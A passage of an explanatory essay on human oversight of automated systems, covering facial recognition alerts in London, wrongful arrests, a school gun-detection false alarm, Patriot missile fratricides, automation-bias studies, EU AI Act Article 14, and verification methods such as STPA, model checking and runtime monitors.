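Redactions also make individual cases hard to check. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three deaths that an investigation found in partly redacted federal records. In a case near Phoenix, a pickup hit a Tesla that had stopped on a motorway at 3 a.m., killing the Tesla's driver. Electrek's *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* reports that the crash investigators did not know the car's driver-assist system had been engaged. If so, they had no reason to ask whether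 the driver or the car had stopped it there.

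## When a surveillance alert must be confirmed by a person

A driver supervising a partly automated car may get no warning when the car makes a mistake, whereas people who check surveillance alerts get plenty of warnings, many of them false, and may have only seconds to decide which ones to act on.

### From a score to a stop

When a passer-by's similarity score reaches the alert threshold on a London police camera, the software sends an operator two pictures, one from the street and one from the watchlist. If the operator thinks they show the same person, officers nearby try to find that person and check their identity. British law generally forbids the police from relying on automated processing alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone.

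Air defence systems handle radar alerts in a similar way. A computer measures an object's speed, height and course and uses rules to classify it as a threat or not, and a crew member can veto the missile launch. The big difference is that a missile battery in automatic mode fires if the operator does nothing, whereas in London nobody gets stopped.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The software detects 80% of the wanted people, which is 8, and raises a false alert for 0.1% of the others, which is about 100. The operator therefore gets about 108 alerts, of which only 8, or 7%, are correct.

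As with phantom braking, most alerts are false because real targets are rare. If 100 of the passers-by were wanted, the same software would produce 80 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so 44% of its alerts would be correct. An operator who learns to trust the alerts in one place may badly misjudge them in another.

### The London trials of 2018 and 2019

For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six deployments from the control room and the street. The system produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had matched 8 to the watchlist correctly and 14 incorrectly.

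Human review seems to have helped, since 36% of the stops were correct, compared with 19% of all alerts. But nobody checked the identity of the people whose alerts the officers rejected, so some of the rejected alerts may have been correct.

Officers were slow to start rejecting alerts. In the first two deployments, they accepted all five alerts they could act on, and all five were wrong. At briefings, commanders told them that an alert was never proof of identity, but one officer also described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list.

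Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". At one deployment, the officers' policy was to stop the person if they couldn't agree about a match. When the control room radioed a description while still comparing the pictures, the officers outside always tried to make the stop. In the last deployment, officers on the street had phones that received alerts at the same time as the control room and also showed weaker matches below the threshold. These officers decided to intervene themselves at least five times and were right twice. In one of the three mistakes, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room then judged the match not credible.

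The control room also made the opposite mistake when it rejected an alert that turned out to be correct. Police made the arrest only because officers on the street had stopped the person anyway. In Soho, one officer was deciding that a match was wrong because of an apparent age difference while his colleague was outside stopping the person, who was wanted. Luck played a large part, because the other alerts in Soho that day were all rejected or led to people the officers couldn't find. These cases therefore don't show that officers should always intervene.

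The control room operators had more time to assess an alert when officers stood further from the camera, but the officers then lost more people. When officers stood directly beneath the camera, a matched person walked past them within seconds. At one deployment, operators received a single alert in ten hours, and Bainbridge thought people do this kind of monitoring badly.

The alert threshold was 0.55. Readers can use the scores listed for 37 of the 42 alerts to work out what a stricter threshold would have done.

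| Threshold | Alerts | Confirmed as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.64, the officers would have had no false alerts to reject, but the system would have missed five of the eight people they correctly identified.

### What the police report now

The force now sets the threshold at 0.64 everywhere, although a score from newer software may not be equivalent to the same score in 2018. The rows in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts between January and mid-October. Of those alerts, 17 were confirmed false, or one for every 270,000 faces, compared with one in 1,000 in the invented example.

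About 50 alerts are listed as unconfirmed, and the force counted them all as true. Even if they were all false, false alerts would make up only about 2% of the total. The rows contain a few clerical errors, but none that would affect the overall result. A record of alerts can't show how many wanted people walked past without triggering one.

About half of the alerts led to an arrest, and more than a third led to no action. An alert counts as "true" if the software found the right person, whether or not the police had grounds to arrest them. The watchlist includes people whom officers only want to check, such as sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*, Big Brother Watch objects that most of the people flagged in an earlier year were not wanted for arrest. That objection is compatible with the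 force's claim that its software is accurate.

Results from smaller deployments need careful reading. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, that many faces would produce about two false alerts, so one was not unusual. The trial produced no correct alerts, perhaps because it began with a limited watchlist. Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Metropolitan Police's rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce no false alerts about half the time.

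These figures are weaker evidence about the people checking the alerts. In the year to September 2025, the system falsely flagged ten people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force doesn't say why the four were not stopped. Even if officers had rejected all four matches, human review would have missed six of the ten errors. Ten cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the improvement since 2019 came more from the software and the threshold than from better checking.

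Eight of the ten people were black. The force said that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether that is right depends partly on what share of the passers-by were black. If half were black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, at least eight of ten falsely flagged people would be black about 5% of the time. If a third were black, the figure would be about 0.3%. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because software is more likely to confuse people who resemble each other.

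The force is also moving towards fixed cameras that staff monitor remotely. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed such cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Training is especially important for remote checks because the reviewer can't see the person directly. The UK's data protection regulator found that the force was not refreshing its live face recognition training or officially recording who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

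### A match with the wrong brother

On 23 February 2024, a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and the director of Big Brother Watch later challenged the police force's policy in court.

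The High Court of Justice dismissed the claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The judges found that the force's policy, adopted after the stop, set clear enough limits on where police could use the cameras and whom they could look for. They did not rule on how well the technology works.

Thompson's case shows a weakness in this kind of check that better training may not fix. Brothers can look alike to a person for the same reasons they do to a network. The operator compares the same two pictures as the software, so she is most likely to make a mistake when the software has made one. A different check, such as looking at an identity document, can reveal the mistake, but only after the police have stopped an innocent person.

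### Experiments on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested whether people rely on a computer when better evidence is available. Students in a simple flight simulation had to watch gauges, which were always correct, and respond to certain readings. Some worked alone, while others had a computer aid that was usually right and signalled when to act.

When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, which is called a commission error. An operator who confirms a false surveillance alert makes this second kind of error. If a wanted person passes a camera without triggering an alert,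 the operator may miss them, which would be an omission error.

The students were not professionals and nobody's life was at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to police officers. The design is still convincing because the students could have checked whether the aid was right by looking at the gauges.

Face matching is harder because there is no gauge to check. White and colleagues (2015) showed people a target face and eight candidates that software had picked from a large database. Students made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better, but specially trained examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher. Experience alone doesn't seem to teach this skill, probably because officers rarely find out which decisions were wrong.

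Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) had 376 volunteers rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw a label giving an earlier decision on whether the faces matched, and the label shifted their ratings towards that decision. They could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with the label as without it, so they were still looking at the faces, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label than to disagree. It made no difference whether they thought the earlier decision came from a computer or a person.

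An operator can also err by rejecting correct alerts, especially after a long run of false ones. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were right. An operator who did this with the 108 alerts in the invented example, accepting 7% of them at random, would on average act on fewer than one of the eight correct ones. A real operator has pictures to compare and should do much better. But reminding her that the software is often wrong may lead her to accept fewer false alerts only by rejecting more correct ones, unless she also gets better at telling them apart.

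### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

Some of the best documented wrongful arrests came from searches of stored images, where there was no crowd and no need to hurry. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Software had matched a blurred picture from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photo. The police then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him.

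In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Face recognition software had matched her to the suspect, and the victim then picked an old photo of her from a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

In both cases a person confirmed the match, but this added little evidence. Face recognition software searches a large collection of photos for the face most like the one in the image. If the culprit isn't in the collection, the software may still find an innocent person who looks very similar, and a witness is then likely to choose that person from the line-up. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They need independent evidence, such as proof that the suspect was near the scene.

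SC Media also mentions a British man whom police wrongly arrested after a match, but gives no details. The Metropolitan Police says that none of its false live alerts in the year to September 2025 led to an arrest.

### The gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was holding an empty crisp packet when Omnilert's software, which is trained to detect guns in camera images, raised an alert. Police officers arrived, drew their guns, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him.

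At least two sets of people had reviewed the alert before the police came. Omnilert said its review team had verified the image, then passed it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The principal told parents that the district's team had quickly cancelled the alert after confirming there was no weapon. But she contacted the school's police officer, and he called the local station for support. The superintendent said the principal had not realised the alert had been cancelled.

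The first reviewers made the same mistake as the software, and the second reviewers corrected it. The correction had no effect because the principal already had the alert and acted on it without knowing it had been cancelled. Omnilert said the system had worked as designed, since its purpose was to flag a possible threat for people to assess. This describes the detector fairly, but it is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, because a rejected alert still brought armed officers to a teenager.

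A school could send alerts to the principal only after the safety team has confirmed them. Any delay could lead to deaths if the gun is real, which is a strong objection if a review takes minutes but a much weaker one if it takes seconds. If the school wants everyone to see the first alert at once, the cancellation has to reach the same people just as prominently, and anyone about to call the police should have to check whether the alert is still active.

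### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The same problem is much older than trained networks. Patriot, the US Army's air defence missile system, used conventional automation to classify radar contacts in the Iraq war. According to Breaking Defense, two of its 11 launches hit friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

Much of Patriot's software came from an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere, where almost every contact would be hostile. Patriot worked lower down, among many friendly aircraft, but the software was still biased towards shooting. Suppose it classifies 99% of hostile contacts and 1% of friendly aircraft as threats. If 99% of contacts are hostile, almost every target it selects is a real threat. If only 1% are hostile, half of its targets are friendly. Neither the operators nor the Army's leaders had understood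 the bias.

Accounts of the Tornado's destruction differ on whether the crew or the system fired. Breaking Defense says the batteries were in automatic mode and would fire unless a person stopped them. The British military inquiry said the crew launched the missile after the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms. In both accounts, the crew could have prevented the launch but had little time and little reason to doubt the classification.

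The Army then changed the procedure to put people in control. It left the computers in automatic mode so that they could keep tracking targets, but put the launchers on standby. When a sensor glitch showed an incoming Scud missile, an officer told a crew to "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that they should prepare to fire. But this reconnected the launchers to the computer, which immediately launched a missile. It killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an F-18 pilot. In this case of mode confusion, the officer unintentionally removed the human veto, which depended on the launchers staying on standby.

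John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He also rejected the idea that more automation requires less expertise. Operators need to know a complex system very well to judge when to intervene. Hawley did not think the Army's improvements to training after 2003 went far enough.

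Hawley's argument fits the Tornado case well but explains the F-18 case less completely, because a better design would not have let one ambiguous order both prepare the launchers and allow automatic fire. Training also can't give operators more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that people could surrender their judgement to a nuclear warning system in a crisis, but also think well-used automation could give leaders more time to decide. That time may help a person with a veto more than another recommendation would.

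### Article 14 and the two-person check

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

The law is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. This is a large exception because these authorities are the most likely to use the technology. The rule also doesn't cover systems that detect guns, because they identify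 objects rather than people.

An amendment in 2026 postponed the start of these duties from 2 August that year to 2 December 2027. The EU's ban on most live face recognition by police in public places already applies. Neither the duties nor the ban binds the police in London. The British government plans its own law and an independent body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

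A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of correct alerts and rejects 90% of false ones. The table applies these rates to the 108 alerts from the invented example.

| Review | Correct alerts accepted | False alerts accepted | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| One person | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Two people, independent mistakes | 6.5 | 1 | 87% |
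| Two people, identical mistakes | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |

Real pairs will fall between the last two rows and, judging by the experiments, may be closer to the last one than lawmakers hoped. In a follow-up study, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a computer's bad recommendations. Training people about automation bias reduced these errors but did not help them notice problems the computer had missed. If the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's answer, it will probably influence her, as the labels influenced people in the face-matching experiment.

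The word "separately" in Article 14 is therefore important. Separate review would be a much stronger check if the second reviewer could not see the first decision. Two people comparing the same pictures of two brothers might still both be wrong, so the check would be stronger still if the second reviewer had different evidence, such as a view from another camera.

Under Article 14's two-person rule, nobody acts if the reviewers disagree, whereas officers in the London trial who disagreed made the stop. For a face match, the EU's rule seems better, because a mistaken stop harms the person stopped, while police may get another chance to find someone they miss. The rule would be harder to defend for a possible gun in a school, where wrongly rejecting an alert could lead to many deaths.

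Article 14 doesn't set a required accuracy for reviewers, and their actual accuracy is hard to measure from police records of alerts. Airports measure screeners' accuracy by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and counting how many the screeners miss. Police could similarly mix known false and known correct matches into an operator's alerts, and cancel these test alerts before anyone went out to make a stop.

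## How engineers look for conflicts before a system enters service

Test alerts measure how well operators catch errors in a system already running. Engineers can find many conflicts earlier, while fixes still cost little, by using diagrams, equations and tables of modes.

### When a command would be unsafe

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with a diagram of who controls what. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain that older methods work best when a broken part causes the accident. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed, as the autopilot did at Nagoya.

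Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car leaving its lane. Then they draw a diagram of the driver, controller, steering motor and car, with arrows for commands and feedback. For every command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could happen.

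The table applies these questions to a lane-keeping controller's command to steer left.

| Command to steer left | Unsafe when | What happens with the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Given | She is steering right to avoid a box | She has to fight the wheel |
| Withheld | The car is drifting off the road to the right | She isn't steering because she thinks the controller is |
| Given too late | She has already begun to correct the drift | The two corrections add up and the car swerves left |
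| Stopped too soon | The car is halfway round a left-hand bend | She has relaxed her grip and the car runs wide |
| Held too long | The car is back in the middle of its lane | She has to steer right to stay there |

Each row leads to a requirement. The first row might require the controller to give way when the driver steers firmly right. But a driver asleep against the wheel may also be turning it firmly right, and the second row requires the controller to keep her on the road. STPA reveals this conflict but doesn't resolve it.

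The analysis also doesn't estimate how likely or serious each case is. Boeing had considered a false activation of MCAS but expected pilots to correct one within seconds. The analysis depends on the diagram too, so it will miss a conflict with anyone the analysts left out of it. Barrett and colleagues offer prompts for finding causes specific to AI, but these cover only a simple control loop. They leave controllers that combine a human and an AI, as in shared control, for later work.

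### Searching every combination of modes

*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) describes a way to search for mode confusion automatically. Engineers write down how the machine changes mode and how the operator believes it does. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of events and reports any that put the machine in a different mode from the one the operator expects.

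The car with manual, cruise and hands-free modes has few enough modes to check by hand. Its driver doesn't notice when the lane markings fade and the car drops to cruise, and she doesn't know that braking switches it to manual.

The car has three modes, and the driver may believe it is in any of the three, which makes nine pairs of real and believed modes. If the car starts in manual and the driver knows it, only four of these pairs can occur. In two of those four, she believes the car is in hands-free when it is really in cruise or manual. Each mistake takes two events, the first of which is pressing the hands-free button.

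Suppose the designer adds a chime that sounds when the car drops to cruise. A second search still finds two mismatches. The chime has removed one, but if the driver now taps the brake in cruise, she will believe the car is still in cruise when it is in manual. The mismatches disappear only if she also learns that braking cancels the automation, or if the car alerts her when it does.

A real autopilot has far too many combinations to check by hand. Twenty yes/no settings in the machine and ten in the operator's mental model of it make 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. Most published examples come from aviation. In one, a model checker found the same sequence of events that had led to a missed altitude in a flight simulator, and the researchers then used the model to test fixes.

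The search results depend on how accurately engineers describe what the operator believes. Rushby suggests basing this description on human factors experts or training materials. A description based on training materials leaves out what pilots forget or pick up from other aircraft, while one based on interviews may fit only the people interviewed. Even so, a mismatch between the system and the training materials is worth fixing, because it could affect anyone who learned from them.

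A model checker also doesn't show how long a mismatch lasts or whether the operator would notice it in time. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) therefore combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation. A simulation can include timing and the aircraft's motion, but it covers only the cases that engineers run.

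### Proving what a fuzzy controller will do

A solver is a program that looks for numbers that meet a set of conditions, or proves that there are none. To prove a requirement, engineers use the solver to look for cases that break it. If it proves that there are none, the requirement holds for every possible reading.

The fuzzy braking controller suits a solver because its membership functions are made of straight lines. If the controller multiplies degrees instead of taking the smaller one, its four rules reduce to a single formula for gaps g of 20 to 40 metres and closing speeds v of 5 to 15 m/s:

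braking = 60 − 2g + 4v.

At 30 metres and 8 m/s, the formula gives 32%, the same result as working through the rules. With other braking levels, the formula might also contain a term in g × v. The corners of the membership functions divide all possible readings into nine regions, each with its own formula, so the solver works through nine short problems.

Suppose the requirement is that the car must never brake when the car in front is pulling away. The solver would quickly find a counterexample, such as a gap of 10 metres and a closing speed of −3 m/s, where the controller brakes at 40%. This fault made the car brake at a green light. But if the requirement is to brake at 30% or more whenever the gap is at most 25 metres and the closing speed is at least 5 m/s, there is no counterexample.

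In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues used a solver to check a fuzzy controller that balances a one-metre pendulum upright. The controller had seven words for the angle and seven for its rate of change, which gave 49 rules and 36 regions. They proved that it pushes back whenever the pendulum is leaning and falling further in the same direction. When they deliberately put in a wrong rule, the solver found the region where the rule caused a problem.

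They could not prove that the pendulum always settles. The usual proof needs a function V, similar to energy, that is zero when the pendulum is upright and still, positive otherwise, and never increases. With x₁ for the angle and x₂ for its rate of change, they tried

V = ½x₂² + a(1 − cos x₁),

where a is a constant. V never increased at any point they tested in a simulation, but the solver found increases between those points in eight of the 36 regions. This doesn't show that the controller is unstable, since a different V might work.

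The same V also failed for the conventional controller they used as a comparison, which pushes back in proportion to the angle and its rate of change. For that controller, a better choice does exist. The function

V = ½x₂² + 169.5x₁² − 14.715(1 − cos x₁)

changes at a rate of −22.8x₂², which is never positive. At least for the conventional controller, then, the fault lay in the choice of function. The pendulum study also covered only angles up to about 7 degrees.

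In Arnett's later work on an unmanned aircraft, a solver found faults in a fuzzy controller. *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a Research Outreach feature that his team approved, describes the controller, which uses five distance sensors to steer along a virtual corridor. A genetic algorithm had tuned its rules. One of its four requirements was to turn away from a wall less than 50 metres to the side. The solver showed that the controller still broke several requirements, so it was not proved safe as a whole.

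In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), Ernest, Arnett and Phillips used counterexamples to correct a fuzzy program and then proved that it met all four of its requirements. However, the program played parts of the computer game StarCraft 2, which is a much more controlled setting than a road or the sky.

In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) present a fuzzy model that estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make. They argue that its 411 rules would suit a solver, but they did not run one. An engineer might use a solver to prove, for example, that the estimate falls to zero when the model rates any part as fully damaged.

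Such a proof, even if it covered every requirement, would apply only to the damage that the model estimates, which may differ from the actual damage in the engine. The model uses sensor readings averaged over the cruise, which reveal little about wear in the fan. In simulated data, its typical error was about 20 flights when only the fan was failing, compared with 10 to 13 for other faults, and it tended to overestimate the engine's remaining life.

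### How much harder neural networks are to prove

Many neural networks are also made of straight-line pieces. Each of their units passes on its total only if the total is positive, so it is either on or off. Once an engineer fixes which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula. These networks are hard to check because they can have so many pieces. A network with 300 such units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, compared with the pendulum controller's 36 regions. Solvers can rule out most patterns without checking each one, but they still cannot handle large networks.

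The number of readings causes a similar problem. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain that the difficulty of checking safety over all possible situations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten test values for each reading, two readings give 100 combinations to check and 12 readings give a trillion. Proofs about networks therefore often cover a single output or a simplified system, as the early work on ACAS Xu did.

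Fuzzy controllers can grow in the same way. Henry and colleagues calculate that a single fuzzy system would need 1,594,323 rules to cover their 13 sensors with three words for each. They reduced this to 411 by arranging small fuzzy systems in a tree. A controller's size therefore seems to matter more for proof than whether it is fuzzy. Keeping the system small may also make it less accurate. Their model's typical error was 11.5 flights, while a compact neural network had achieved 8.2 on similar but not identical data.

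### A monitor can overrule both driver and controller

When engineers can't prove that a complex controller is safe, they can add a runtime monitor. In a design called Simplex, the monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when the complex one is about to do something unsafe. Engineers can design the monitor without knowing how the complex controller works.

A monitor needs a measure of safety. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, it could be the gap minus the distance needed to stop. With brakes that slow the car by 8 m/s every second, that is

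B = g − v²/16.

At a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, B is 5 metres. At 22 m/s, B falls to −0.25 metres, and braking alone can no longer prevent a crash.

The monitor has to act before B becomes negative, so it must look ahead. Henzinger and colleagues' method calculates the whole region the system could reach within a short time and checks all of it. If a car needs three seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, it has to look 3.2 seconds ahead, because each check takes time and its result must remain valid until the next check finishes. They demonstrated the method on a task where one satellite approaches another. The method checks far fewer situations than a proof made in advance, but a warning during a flight comes too late to redesign the controller.

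The monitor can also conflict with the driver. Suppose a trained controller correctly steers around the stationary vehicle into an empty lane, and the driver agrees with the manoeuvre. The monitor accounts only for braking, so it overrides them both and brakes hard in the middle of the swerve, using up grip that the tyres need for steering.

The designer therefore has to decide whether the driver can override the monitor. If she can, the monitor can't protect anyone from her mistakes, but without an override she might be unable to stop it when it acts on a false reading. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid a similar conflict with its own software.

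A monitor also adds modes. If it can be active or inactive in each of the car's three modes, the model checker has 18 pairs to consider instead of nine. Engineers should repeat the hazard analysis and the search for mode confusion with the monitor included. They should also check what happens when the monitor hands back control, because if it does so as soon as B is slightly positive, it might have to take over again a moment later.

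### What aviation and driver-assistance rules require

Under its AI Act, the EU must take Article 14's requirements on human oversight into account when it writes rules for the aircraft and car industries. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars.

The detailed aviation rules on machine learning were still unfinished in 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy AI in 2025 and proposed a third version of its guidance in 2026. Henry and colleagues list three expectations for software that monitors engines: developers must define the conditions in which it works and detect inputs outside them, identify where it performs worse, and give explanations that maintenance staff can use.

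EASA's 2024 guidance grades AI systems by how much authority people keep. At Level 1, the system assists and a person decides. At Level 2, it can also act, but a person supervises it and can intervene. At Level 3, a person steps in only after an alert, or not at all. Partly automated cars have shown that relying on an alert is risky because the system may not detect its own mistake.

UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The driver must be able to override the system at any time. The system must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give stronger warnings if she isn't, and bring the car to a stop if she doesn't respond. The United States does not apply this regulation.

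UN Regulation No. 79, an older rule on steering, limits the force needed to override steering assistance to 50 newtons at the wheel. That is about 50 times the force that cancelled the controller in the Delft simulator, so two cars that both comply could feel very different to a driver in an emergency.

### An oversight plan for air traffic control

Rules that require oversight do not specify who should watch for what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for deciding this. It divides oversight into three layers: people who check individual outputs as they appear, specialists who look for patterns and correct the system, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. For each layer, the organisation writes down what people monitor, how they assess risk and what they can do about it.

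One example is an air traffic control centre where AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new flight paths. An air traffic controller can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it or ask a pilot or supervisor to check it. If the risk is serious, she can switch off part of the system and return to manual procedures. Engineers later study the recorded predictions and decisions to find out why the AI was wrong.

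Filling in the template reveals several possible weaknesses. An air traffic controller may be too busy to check the AI, or may assume that her supervisor is doing so. A recommendation can solve one conflict between aircraft and create another. The AI is supposed to free air traffic controllers from working out flight paths in their heads, but they need that skill to recognise a bad prediction. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

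The paper fills in the template for air traffic control, hiring, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Doing this for hiring revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. But the paper reports no trial in which operators used the resulting plans, so there is no evidence yet that the template helps people catch more errors. Researchers could test this in an air traffic control simulator by inserting wrong recommendations and comparing how many of them teams catch, and how many correct ones they reject, with and without the plan.
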